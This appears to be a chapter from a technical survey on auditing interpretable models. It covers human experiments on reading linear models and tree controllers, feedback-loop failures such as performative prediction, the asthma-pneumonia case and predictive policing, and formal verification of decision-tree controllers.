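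Another approach trains the language model to pass its predictions through named concepts. An auditor can then see which concepts contributed to a predicted word, and a developer can switch a concept off. Concept leakage remains a risk, and some designs add a channel for unnamed information. Closing that channel may reduce accuracy, because a fixed list of concepts is unlikely to cover everything that helps to predict the next word. The developer has to measure accuracy with the channel closed, because a score obtained with it open also depends on information that people can't read.

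## Whether people find faults by reading a model

Earlier sections describe several faults found by reading, including those in the small heating tree and the account fraud scorecard. These examples show that a fault can be visible in a model, but not how often a reader would notice it. Finding that out takes experiments with readers.

Reading a model can involve at least four abilities, which the heating tree illustrates:

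- Predicting an output: the reader works out that the tree turns the heating on at 19 °C with no sun.
- Spotting a wrong output: the reader learns that the tree answered "off" for a sunny room at 12 °C, and objects.
- Spotting a wrong rule: without any particular case, the reader sees that the question about sunlight overrides even severe cold.
- Foreseeing behaviour over many steps: the reader works out how warm the house will be after a week of such decisions.

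Someone could be excellent at the first and still accept every wrong answer the tree gives.

### Pricing apartments with a visible or hidden model

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four randomised experiments with 3,800 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They preregistered their hypotheses, meaning that they put them on record before collecting the data. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a linear model. Its smaller version was

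price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The larger version kept these three numbers and added weights for six more features, including the number of bedrooms and the distance to the subway. Some participants saw the weights, and others saw only a box labelled "model". Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment. After rounding to the nearest $100,000, the two versions gave the same price for every apartment but one, so differences in participants' behaviour came from how the team presented the model.

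The first study had 1,250 participants, including a group without a model. Everyone practised on ten apartments and then judged twelve new ones. For each new apartment, people with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the sale price.

The last two apartments tested whether people would notice a bad prediction. One was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms that had sold for $649,000, but the small model priced it at $1.19 million. The other was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model priced it at about $1.5 million, adding $1,050,000 for the bathrooms alone.

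The second study repeated the first with 750 new people and prices divided by ten, in case New York's prices had confused the participants.

### How large the effects were

The paper reports its main results as test statistics rather than effect sizes. The table converts them into Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

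| Study | Predicting the model's price | Following it on ordinary apartments | Correcting it on invented apartments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 better | 0.06, not significant | 0.19 less |
| 2 | 0.98 better | 0.06, not significant | 0.34 less |
| 3 | not measured | 0.09, not significant | 0.01 less, not significant |
| 4, no warning | not measured | not measured | 0.37 and 0.35 less |
| 4, with warning | not measured | not measured | 0.00 and 0.16 less, not significant |

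The first column of results compares the small visible model with the other three presentations, the second compares it with the large hidden model, and the last compares visible models with hidden ones.

People who saw the small model's weights were much better at predicting its output (d = 0.88). A random person from that group would do better at this than a random person from the others about 73% of the time. They did not follow the model's predictions more closely on ordinary apartments, although doing so would have made their own estimates more accurate. People with a model were more accurate than people without one, but less accurate than the model alone.

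On the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw the weights stayed closer to the inflated price than people who did not. The difference was about $37,000 in the first study, or 2.5% of the model's price, and about 4.5% in the second. "Correcting" here means how far people moved away from that price on average. The studies did not count how many people noticed that something was wrong, and the apartment was invented, so it has no true price to compare with.

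The first study's result for the real two-bathroom apartment is puzzling. Showing people the model's weights had no significant effect on how far their estimates were from the model's price (d of about 0.07), but the paper reports that it clearly reduced their accuracy against the true price (d of about 0.36). For any estimate between the two prices, these distances add up to a fixed total, so the effects should be similar in size. Someone could check this with the team's public code and data. The finding for the three-bathroom apartment is better supported because it appeared in three of the four studies.

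People who saw all eight weights of the large model predicted its output worse than any other group, including people who saw the same model as a closed box. The difference between them and the other three groups combined was about 0.6 in the first study and 0.7 in the second. The team had not planned this comparison, but the result is a problem for auditors because few useful components have only two features.

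### Why visible weights might hide an error

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two explanations. One is *information overload*, in which people busy with the numbers in the model may overlook something odd about the apartment. The other is *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. In the first two studies, people gave their own estimate while their guess of the model's price was still on the screen. Those who understood the small model had correctly guessed that it would predict a high price, and they may have kept their own estimates close to that guess.

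In the third study, 999 people priced all twelve apartments before seeing any model, then saw its predictions and revised their estimates. The disadvantage of visible weights disappeared. But this study also stopped asking people to guess the model's output and cut the practice to three apartments, so it cannot show which change mattered.

It also gave a second measure of how closely people follow a model:

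weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's price − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $900,000, sees a prediction of $1.3 million and settles on $1.1 million has a weight of 0.5. The small visible model and the large hidden one did not differ significantly on this measure either. People also did not treat the same predictions differently when they were labelled as coming from a "human expert".

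In the pilot for this study, participants priced one apartment, saw the model's price, revised theirs and moved on to the next. Participants who could see inside the small model gave first estimates closer to its predictions, before they had seen those predictions. The team suspects that they had absorbed the model's weight of $350,000 per bathroom. If so, a person who has studied the weights may no longer have an independent opinion to compare with the output.

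The fourth study, with 800 people, tested overload more directly. It used only the small model, removed the guessing step, and added a second invented apartment with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. For half of the participants, a red message beside the invented apartments pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

Without the warning message, people again corrected the model less when they could see its weights, so anchoring on their own guess of its output cannot be the whole explanation. With the message, the difference was zero for the larger apartment and 0.16 for the smaller one, reductions of 0.37 and 0.19. A rough calculation from the group sizes puts the margin of error on each reduction at about 0.28, so only the first is clearly more than chance.

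"Overload" also seems too strong a word for a formula with three numbers. Perhaps people focused on bathrooms and floor area because the formula included them, and missed the clue in the number of bedrooms, which the small model doesn't use. The 2021 version of the paper compares this to the "broken leg problem". A model may accurately predict how often people go to the cinema, but anyone who knows that a particular person has just broken a leg should overrule it. The red message would help under either explanation, since it shows people where to look.

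Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose three ideas to test: asking people for their own estimate first, hiding the weights until someone requests them, and training a second model to flag unusual cases. Flagging those cases would be harder for a model than it was for the experimenters, who already knew which cases were unusual because they had chosen them.

### From apartment hunters to auditors

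Participants earned between $1.00 and $2.50 for pricing apartments, and nobody asked them to examine the model. They were in a similar position to a nurse who uses a scorecard for one patient after another, or an operator who watches a controller and can overrule it. The studies are good evidence that showing such people the weights does not automatically help and can do slight harm. An auditor who works through sample cases with the weights on the screen may run the same risk.

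A trained auditor would normally start with the model instead, and could ask whether another bathroom is worth $350,000 in a one-bedroom apartment. The researchers designed their traps this way. They read their own model and saw that it overvalued extra bathrooms, and they say this would have been harder with a black box. They knew the model well and were looking for a weakness, as an auditor should.

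Kaur and colleagues (2020) studied how data scientists used two tools described earlier, additive models and SHAP. According to the 2021 version of *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, the study found that data scientists trusted the tools too much and misused them. This is more relevant to auditing than the behaviour of apartment hunters, and it counts against the hope that professional readers avoid these problems. It doesn't show whether the same people would have found more or fewer faults without seeing the model.

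The same paper cites an experiment by Lage and colleagues (2019) in which lay people predicted the output of decision sets, which are collections of if-then rules. Both the size of the model and the number of separate ideas they had to keep in mind affected how well they did. This agrees with the contrast between two and eight visible weights, so a result for one small model is weak evidence about a larger one of the same type.

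### People tracing controllers

Studies of readable controllers have mostly tested whether people can follow a single decision. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Silva, Killian and colleagues gave 15 people three controllers for balancing a pole on a cart: a decision tree, a rule list and a simplified neural network. Participants worked out which action each controller would take in five states, then rated how understandable and usable the controller was.

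The 15 participants rated the tree and the list significantly higher than the network and finished significantly faster with them. The published statistic implies an agreement of 0.87 between participants on the order of the three by time, where 1 would mean that all 15 had the same order. The network was a simplified version, since the team had removed its non-linear steps and reduced each weight to one of two values. After seeing the full network at the end, participants consistently reported that they would have given up on it.

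The paper's hypotheses concerned ratings and time rather than correct answers, and participants did not have to judge whether a controller was good. In the paper's tests, the trees averaged 499.5 points on the pole task and the rule lists averaged 414.4. A reader could trace one of these lists quickly and find it clear without realising that it drops the pole sooner than a tree does.

The human study in *ReShap*, the 2026 paper on copying game players, had 50 participants but only four questions. Qian and colleagues showed people a decision tree and states from Ms. Pac-Man, asked which action the tree would choose, and recorded accuracy and time. Participants also rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. The paper presents the results as charts and concludes that the method preserves human comprehensibility and trust.

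That conclusion is difficult to assess. The tracing test did not compare the tree with another kind of model, so it cannot show that the tree was easier to follow. The printed questions also match the printed tree poorly. They list values for features 2, 4 and 12, most of them in the thousands, but the tree begins with feature 13 and its worked example uses values below 12. The questions may come from an earlier version of the tree.

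The tree's features have no names, so even a perfect score would not show that participants could tell a sensible move from a foolish one. The trust ratings do not show this either, because the study included no planted faults, and a rating of 5 would be a bad sign if the tree were wrong.

### Wrong rules and long runs

These experiments therefore give good evidence about how well people predict outputs, at least for very small models, and reasonable evidence about how well they correct wrong outputs. None of them measured how often people find a wrong rule. Some cases are encouraging, including the bathroom weight and the Pong tree, in which Delfosse and colleagues discovered that their controller was following the opponent's paddle. But both teams were reading their own models, and these successes don't show how many faults went unnoticed.

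A proper test would plant known faults in some small models and leave others sound. Half of the auditors would read the models, and the other half could only run them on inputs of their choice. The researchers would have to count false alarms as well as faults found, because a correct weight can look wrong. For example, the large apartment model has a negative weight on the total number of rooms, which corrects for the overlap with bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that some participants mistook this weight for an error. An auditor who objected to every odd-looking weight would catch all the planted faults that looked odd, but would also reject sound models.

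These experiments also did not ask readers to predict behaviour over many steps. Pricing one apartment has no effect on the next, and the pole and Ms. Pac-Man studies presented separate states instead of whole runs. The MountainCar rule printed for SILVER, for example, always pushes right. A participant could correctly predict its action in five states and give it the highest rating for clarity without realising that the car never leaves the valley. To realise that, the participant would also have to know how steep the hill is and how weak the engine is.

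## What the feedback loop does to a component that reads well

The MountainCar rule that always pushes right is easy to read, and it fails because of a hill that appears nowhere in the rule. A controller with only one weight can fail in the same way.

### One weight and a late reading

Let x be the number of degrees by which a room is above its target temperature. At each step, a controller changes the temperature by

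u = −kx

If the controller uses the current temperature, the next error is x(t+1) = (1 − k)x(t). Each step multiplies the error by 1 − k, so the room settles at its target for any k between 0 and 2. If the thermometer reading is one step old, the equation becomes

x(t+1) = x(t) − kx(t−1)

The table shows both cases for k = 1.2, in a room that starts one degree too warm:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
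|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current reading | 1.00 | −0.20 | 0.04 | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Reading one step old | 1.00 | −0.20 | −1.40 | −1.16 | 0.52 | 1.91 | 1.29 | −1.01 | −2.55 |

At step 1, the room is already slightly too cool, but the old reading still shows it as one degree too warm, so the controller cools it by another 1.2 degrees.

We can find the safe weights by assuming that the error changes by the same factor z at every step, which turns the equation into z² − z + k = 0. If k is between 0 and 0.25, the error shrinks without swinging. Above 0.25, the solutions are two complex numbers of size √k, so the error swings back and forth, and the swings change by a factor of √k per step. They die out only if k is below 1. At k = 1.2, they grow by almost 10% per step.

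If the reading is current, k = 1 is the ideal weight because it removes the whole error in one step. If the reading is one step old, the same weight makes the error repeat the cycle 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1. If it is two steps old, the room's temperature settles only for k below about 0.62.

To work out whether the room will settle, an auditor needs to know the age of the reading as well as the number 1.2. The auditor can then find the answer by comparing two numbers, which is a good argument for simple controllers. The next section covers proofs of safe behaviour, which extend this kind of calculation.

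### A smooth controller copied as a tree that switches

A controller can also fail to settle because it can make only a few different corrections. Suppose a smooth controller uses u = −0.5x, which halves the error at every step. A tree with one question copies it as "−0.5 if x is above zero, otherwise +0.5". Starting from an error of 0.8, the tree moves the error to 0.3, then −0.2, and then back and forth between those two values forever.

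Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) found this behaviour in a simulated pole on a cart, described in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*. Their neural network could apply any force from −3 to 3 and kept the pole almost still. They copied it into a decision tree with at most seven questions on any path. They added random noise to the network's actions while recording it, so that the records would include recoveries from near-falls. They also gave the tree a feature that adds the pole's angle to a multiple of its angular velocity, so that one question could test both.

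Both the tree and the network kept the pole up for the full 1,000 steps in all 50 test runs. But the tree rapidly switched the direction of the force, and the pole swung between two angles on either side of upright. The tree never lost control of the pole, so this isn't the compounding copying error that ruins cloned controllers. Both earned the same reward despite this difference, because the reward is one point for every step the pole stays up, however much it swings.

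The study is a student project, and some of its details are unreliable. It gives the swing as about ±0.5 radians, but a run ends if the pole passes ±0.209, so one of these figures must be wrong. It also claims that its results mathematically prove the swing stays within limits, which 50 simulated runs can't do. The switching is still credible because control theory predicts it.

An auditor reading the tree could suspect the problem if the leaves on either side of upright push firmly in opposite directions and no leaf between them pushes gently. How far and how fast the pole swings depends on the cart, the pole and the time between decisions. Al-Tamari and Kadour warn that the switching could wear out real hardware and suggest smoothing the tree's output with a filter. That could help, but a filter also delays the response, and a delay can cause problems too, as in the example of the room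 with the old reading.

### Retraining on data that the model has changed

Some components change the data that engineers later use to retrain them. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In their example, a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

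Suppose that the number of defaults per 100 borrowers averages

10 + 0.5 × (predicted number)

The bank trains its first model on records from before it used any predictions, so the model predicts that 10 borrowers in 100 will default. With that model in use, 15 in 100 default. The bank retrains, the new model predicts 15, and defaults rise to 17.5 in 100. Further rounds give 18.75, 19.375 and so on towards 20, where the prediction and the outcome agree.

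A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data that result from using it. Retraining a stable model returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ / β

Here ε is the most the data can shift per unit of change in the model's parameters. γ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and β is an upper limit on how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the parameters or the data change. For a model that predicts one number with squared error, γ and β are equal, so ε must be below 1. The bank has ε = 0.5, and each retraining halves the distance to 20.

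Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. Suppose a navigation app predicts the delay on a road, drivers avoid roads with long predicted delays, and the actual delay is 10 minutes minus the prediction. The app predicts 10, the road empties, and the delay is 0. After retraining, it predicts 0, everyone takes the road, and the delay is 10 again. Here ε is 1, which is just too large. Training on both rounds together gives a prediction of 5, which is stable. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that keeping data from earlier rounds lets retraining converge for a broader class of problems. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) extends convergence results to neural networks by measuring how the data change with the model's predictions instead of its parameters.

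A stable model can be perfectly accurate and still do harm. At the bank's stable point, the model predicts 20 defaults and 20 occur, but half of them happen only because of the predictions. The model is a single number, so reading it more closely can't reveal this. An auditor who compared successive versions might wonder why the number kept rising, but once the model has settled, the number no longer changes. To find the effect, the bank would have to lend to some randomly chosen borrowers without using the prediction.

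Choosing the model with the smallest error after deployment isn't a safe alternative. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a biased coin whose chance of heads rises with the prediction. In one version, the stable model predicts a 72.2% chance of heads, which matches the actual chance once the prediction is made. The model with the smallest error predicts 75%, which raises the actual chance to only 72.5%. Exaggerating slightly reduces its error because it makes the coin more biased and so easier to predict. A lender that selected models this way could favour ones that make its customers' outcomes more extreme.

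People may also respond to the model itself. In Perdomo and colleagues' simulation of credit scoring, applicants could adjust features such as their number of open credit lines, and they changed a feature more if it had a larger weight. A published scorecard would presumably make this easier, so the readability that helps an auditor can also change the data.

### Asthma and pneumonia

Lipton's pneumonia example comes from a mid-1990s project, which *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes in more detail. The project's researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

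A less accurate rule-learning method produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma directly to intensive care, which is the aggressive treatment that Lipton mentions. The researchers concluded that the neural networks must have learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned. For example, pregnant women might also have received extra care and therefore appeared to be at low risk. The researchers chose logistic regression because they could change its weight on asthma by hand.

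Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model with ten pairwise terms on 9,847 patients from the same project and tested it on another 4,352. It had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression, so this time the readable model was no less accurate. It again predicted a lower risk for asthma patients. It did the same for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the original researchers had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care, and recommend investigating before anyone edits the model.

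The curve for heart rate showed another problem. The records gave 91% of patients a heart rate of zero, because staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal, and no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. If another hospital entered a normal rate as 80 instead of zero, the model would use a part of the curve that no data support.

Lipton warns that a model's decisions can take away the care its predictions depend on, and retraining wouldn't remove this danger. Suppose that 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 20% without it, and that the hospital admits anyone whose predicted risk is above 10%. The first model, trained on patients who had intensive care, predicts 5%, so the hospital sends asthma patients home, where 20% die. A model retrained on the new records predicts 20%, so the hospital admits them to intensive care and the death rate falls to 5%. The next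 model sends them home again. As with the navigation app, retraining never settles, and in every other round 20% of the asthma patients die instead of 5%.

Reading the model exposed the fault, and knowledge of how hospitals had treated asthma explained it. The fault was noticeable because the effect was large enough to make the weight for asthma negative. If intensive care had reduced asthma patients' death rate only to 12%, compared with 11% for other patients, the weight would have been small and positive. Most doctors would have found that sensible, but it would still have hidden most of the danger of sending these patients home. A doctor who corrects the weight has to choose the new value from medical knowledge, because the records contain few asthma patients who went without intensive care.

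### Predictions that make themselves true

A model can also lead to harm even when its weights are completely consistent with medical knowledge. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) imagine a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to reduce overtreatment. It trains a model to predict six-month survival from tumour growth rate. It then treats only the patients with better prospects, assuming that the side effects are worthwhile for them.

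Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy. With invented survival rates for 100 patients of each kind, the result looks like this:

| | Slow-growing | Fast-growing | AUC of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: everyone gets radiotherapy | 60% survive | 40% survive | 0.60 |
| After: only slow-growing tumours get it | 60% survive | 20% survive | 0.71 |

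Under this policy, twenty more patients die within six months, but the model better distinguishes patients who will survive from those who will not, and its AUC rises by more than 0.1. In simulations by van Amsterdam and colleagues, some harmful policies also raised the AUC by more than 0.1 without extreme treatment effects.

An auditor who read the model would see that fast growth lowers the predicted chance of survival. Fast growth does lower the chance of survival, so the weight would only reassure the auditor. The harm comes from the hospital's rule for using the prediction, and from the fact that patients with poor prospects can still benefit most from treatment.

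Monitoring accuracy doesn't solve the problem either, because the meaning of a change in AUC depends on the earlier treatment policy. If the hospital had previously treated nobody, a rise after it began treating patients with better prospects would mean that the treatment had helped them. A fall in AUC can also mean that treatment is working. If doctors start giving an effective drug to people with a high predicted risk of heart attack, fewer of those people have one, and the model becomes worse at separating them from people at low risk. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC might then withdraw the model.

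Calibration, the agreement between predicted and actual rates, gives a slightly better warning. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can be calibrated both before and after deployment only if its use has changed no outcomes. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours but only 20% survive, so a calibration check would show that something had changed. But if the hospital responds by retraining, the new model predicts 20%, the same patients go untreated, and 20% survive. The model is now stable and calibrated, so the check no longer gives a warning.

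The proofs cover a simple case, with one yes-or-no feature and an earlier policy that treated either everyone or no one. Real hospitals are more complicated, so AUC is probably no easier to interpret there. The paper recommends giving a random subset of caregivers access to the model and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of the other caregivers' patients. It also suggests building a model that predicts each patient's outcome with and without treatment. In the example, such a model would show that radiotherapy adds 20 percentage points to the survival rate for fast-growing tumours and nothing for slow-growing ones.

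### Police patrols that produce their own records

In hospitals, the component changed what happened to people, but a component can also distort its data by affecting where data is collected. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) studied programs that send patrols to areas with many recorded crimes, where officers then record more crimes. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) treats this feedback loop as a special case of performative prediction.

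The model is an urn of red and black balls, which represent the crimes recorded in areas A and B respectively. Each day, the police draw a ball and send their only officer to the matching area. They put the ball back, and if the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. Even if both areas have the same crime rate, when the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the long-run share of patrols in area A is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100%.

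If the rates are 10% and 11%, the area with the higher rate eventually gets all the patrols, but this can take a very long time. If each count starts at one and grows at its average rate, that area gets nine in ten patrols only after billions of recorded crimes. In practice, early records and chance would matter more than such a small difference in crime.

Ensign and colleagues also applied an urn model, in which old balls gradually disappear, to estimates of drug crime in Oakland, California. The two areas with the most police records should have received 56.7% and 43.3% of the patrols, but the simulated police eventually sent every patrol to the first. Including crimes reported by residents reduces the problem because reports come from both areas wherever the officer goes. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, the paper's formula gives the first area about 60% of the patrols,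 a modest error. This assumes residents report crimes at the true rate and patrols don't influence their reporting.

An auditor could read the whole rule in one sentence: send patrols in proportion to recorded crimes. It seems fair, and no weight in it is wrong. To find the fault, the auditor has to know that patrols produce the records, so the records measure police attention as well as crime. PredPol, a commercial program that Ensign and colleagues simulated, is almost as easy to read. It estimates an area's crime rate as a constant plus a contribution from each recorded crime that fades with time. In their simulations, its predictions varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the correct shares.

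The repair filters the model's data without changing the model. If area A gets 90% of the patrols and area B gets 10%, the police discard 90% of the records of crimes that officers discover in A and 10% of those in B. With equal crime rates, A then contributes 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 of a day's usual records and B contributes 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the extra patrols no longer make A appear to have more crime. With this filter, PredPol's simulated predictions varied around the correct shares.

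The filter works only if officers find the same proportion of crimes in both areas. If the areas have equal crime but officers in A notice twice as much of it, two-thirds of the patrols still go to A, even with the filter. To detect this, the police would need a measure of crime that doesn't come from their own patrols, such as a survey of victims.

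## Proving properties of a simple controller in its loop

*Formal verification* aims for a proof that covers every possible run, not only the ones that were tested. It needs the controller, a model of the environment, and a property precise enough to be true or false, such as "the room temperature always stays within 1.3 degrees of its target". The model must include limits on disturbances such as the weather, because no controller can keep a room warm against unlimited cold.

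Some controllers choose their actions partly at random. For these, the property to prove in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) is that, from every permitted starting state, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps is at most a given threshold.

### A proof leaf by leaf

Each leaf of a decision tree covers a region of states and gives the same action throughout it. A verifier can therefore apply that action to the whole region at once, add the worst disturbances, and check where the states end up.

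Let x be the number of degrees by which a room is above its target, and suppose

x(t+1) = x(t) + u + d

where d, the effect of weather and people, is between −0.3 and 0.3. The controller is a tree with three leaves. It cools by one degree (u = −1) if x is above 1, heats by one degree (u = 1) if x is below −1, and otherwise does nothing. The claim is that a room that starts within 1.3 degrees of its target stays within 1.3 degrees.

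| Leaf | States it covers | After the action | After any disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cool | 1 to 1.3 | 0 to 0.3 | −0.3 to 0.6 |
| Do nothing | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 | −1.3 to 1.3 |
| Heat | −1.3 to −1 | −0.3 to 0 | −0.6 to 0.3 |

Every range in the last column lies between −1.3 and 1.3, so a room within the limit at one step is also within it at the next and, by the same argument, at every later step. These three lines of arithmetic cover infinitely many temperatures and every possible sequence of disturbances.

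Now suppose the thermometer reading is one step old, as in the unstable loop of the previous section. The room is at 1.0, and the last reading was also 1.0, so the controller does nothing and a disturbance takes the room to 1.3. The controller now receives the old reading of 1.0, does nothing again, and another disturbance takes the room to 1.6. The proof doesn't cover this case, even though the tree is the same, because it applied only to an environment with current readings.

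A verifier can repeat the argument with the delay included by tracking pairs of successive temperatures. If the room's first two temperatures are within 1 degree of the target, the tightest limit on its later distance from the target is about 1.9 degrees. A room that starts on the cold side can overshoot nearly that far, for example with temperatures relative to the target of −0.9, −1.01, −1.01, 0.29, 1.59 and 1.89. It overshoots because the second burst of heating responds to a reading taken before the room had recovered.

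### Lyapunov functions

The three-leaf proof shows that the room stays near its target, but not that it settles there. To prove that a system settles, engineers look for a *Lyapunov function*, a number computed from the state that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and that falls at every step. The energy of a ball rolling in a bowl with friction behaves like this.

Suppose the linear controller u = −kx has an up-to-date reading of x and there are no disturbances. Then x² is a Lyapunov function for any k between 0 and 2, because each step multiplies it by (1 − k)², which is less than 1.

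With a reading that is one step old, x² no longer works, because the error can grow temporarily even in a loop that settles. The function has to include the previous error, y:

V = x² − xy + ky²

At the next step, the error is x − ky and the previous error is x. Putting these into the formula gives exactly k × V. At k = 0.5, a room that starts one degree too warm has the errors 1, 0.5, 0, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.125. The error moves away from zero at one point, but V halves every time. At k = 1.2, V grows by 20% per step. (This V is positive away from the target only if k is above 0.25, so smaller weights need a different formula.)

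A computer can find a formula of this kind for any linear loop that settles. If the environment is nonlinear, the proof may hold only for states near the target, which make up the *region of attraction*.

The Lyapunov function V doesn't have to be readable, as long as a verifier can check its conditions. Researchers have trained neural networks to serve as Lyapunov functions, and *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* extends this approach to continuous-time systems with random disturbances.

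### Proofs for VIPER's trees

Bastani and colleagues wanted decision trees partly because they are easier to verify than the neural networks that VIPER copies. They combined a tree, its environment and the opposite of the desired property into one set of conditions, and had a solver search for a case that satisfies them all. Any such case is a counterexample, and if none exists, the property holds.

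In a toy version of Pong, a ball bounces off three walls and a single paddle at the bottom. A tree with 31 nodes played perfectly in 50 test runs, but the solver found that the paddle could oscillate and miss when the ball started near the edge of the screen. The solver proved that the controller never loses after either of two repairs, which were adding a question to the tree so that it takes a safer action there and making the paddle slightly longer. Each check took under five seconds.

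That proof covers endless games because a ball falling from the upper half of the screen is always moving back up within 40 steps. It assumes the ball has a minimum vertical speed.

The proofs for a pole on a cart are weaker. Using a linear approximation of the physics, the solver took 1.5 seconds to show that a tree with a single question keeps the pole up for the first ten steps. The team also tried to prove that the pole settles upright. Their first tree had kept the pole up in every test but did not make it settle, and neither did the network the tree came from, since the reward required only that the pole not fall. They then copied a classical controller into a tree with a linear formula in each leaf. Using a Lyapunov function and a closer approximation of the physics, they showed in 3.9 seconds that the pole settles under this tree if all four measurements start within 0.03 of zero.

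### From ten steps to two hundred

In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) verified six tree controllers for the pole task, three of them made with VIPER. All six earned close to the maximum reward and passed the ten-step proof, which covers a fifth of a second in the standard version of the task. None passed a proof for 200 steps, and the proof for one stopped at step 27.

One of the VIPER trees failed from 12 of 100 million randomly chosen starting states. A thousand test runs would have had about a 1 in 8,000 chance of including a failure.

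The method represents regions as boxes, with a lowest and highest value for each feature. Boxes make the arithmetic fast, but they tend to include states the system can't reach. Suppose position and velocity are both between 0 and 1, and each step adds the velocity to the position. The new position is between 0 and 2, so the new box contains position 2 with velocity 0, which no starting state can produce. The controller is provably safe if the boxes contain no unsafe states, but a box that does contain one doesn't prove the controller unsafe, because the system may never reach that state.

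König and colleagues use failed proofs to improve the controller. They trace each unsafe box back to earlier states and start half of the new training runs there. On the pole task, this raised the average number of proven steps from 63.8 to at least 92.7, but the average reward fell from 496 to 423. The verifier ran out of memory in 40 of 48 runs.

The results were better on the version of MountainCar with a variable push. None of the 12 original trees provably reached the hilltop within 200 steps from every starting position. After the extra training, 53 of 60 did. But the same procedure without the counterexamples succeeded in 46 of 60 runs, so most of the improvement came from repeated training and checking.

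### Between one decision and the next

A proof about separate steps can miss a violation that begins and ends between two of them. Schilling, Lukina and colleagues (2023), in *Safety verification of decision-tree policies in continuous time*, therefore treat time as continuous. Every 0.02 seconds, their tree for the pole uses two tests to select a push. It selects left if the pole's angle is at or below −0.014 or its angular velocity is at or below −0.201, and right otherwise.

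The method follows each region through the equations of motion until the next decision, then cuts it along the tree's boundaries. The paper's main table and its running text give different times, so both appear here:

| System | Nodes | Proven property | Time in table | Time in text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 5 | pole stays nearly upright forever | 15 s | 40 s |
| MountainCar | 9 | car reaches the top within 132 steps | 7 s | 16 s |
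| Two-link pendulum | 7 | free end reaches the goal height | 101 s | 100 s |
| Two-link pendulum | 9 | free end reaches the goal height | 113 s | 112 s |
| Quadrotor | 177 | drone reaches the end of a corridor without leaving it | 84 s | 6.5 min |

The proof for the pole holds for all time because the new regions eventually all lie inside the old ones, as in the three-leaf example.

Schilling and colleagues found that the computation needed to verify a decision-tree controller depends mainly on how often a region of states straddles one of the tree's boundaries and has to be split. The number of nodes is a poor guide to it. They could not verify a controller for a pole that starts hanging down and has to swing up.

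They also prove that no algorithm can decide for every tree whether its loop stays safe forever, even if the action simply sets the speed at which each part of the state changes. An algorithm can decide whether the loop stays safe for a limited time, but a tree with four leaves could cut one region into as many as 4²⁰ pieces, about a trillion, after 20 decisions. Barceló and colleagues found in their comparison that most questions about a tree's single decisions were fast to answer, but that advantage does not carry over to the loop.

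### Proofs about outputs alone

Many verification results leave out the environment and cover only what the controller can output. In *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*, Paleja, Chen and colleagues (2023) claim that ICCTs, the trees with a short linear formula in each leaf, can be verified in linear time, so a model twice as large takes about twice as long. Verification here means finding the range of outputs to expect for a given range of inputs. Their example is a car whose acceleration should never exceed 5 m/s² when a person is within five metres.

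The claim is plausible because a program can check such a limit by visiting each leaf once. Suppose a leaf sets

acceleration = 0.4 × (distance in metres) − 0.1 × (speed in m/s)

For distances up to 5 metres and speeds up to 20 m/s, this leaf's highest possible value is 0.4 × 5 − 0 = 2, which is within the limit. A car that always stays within the limit can still hit the person, because at 20 m/s it covers 5 metres in a quarter of a second. Proving that the car stops in time would require a model of its brakes and of the person's movements.

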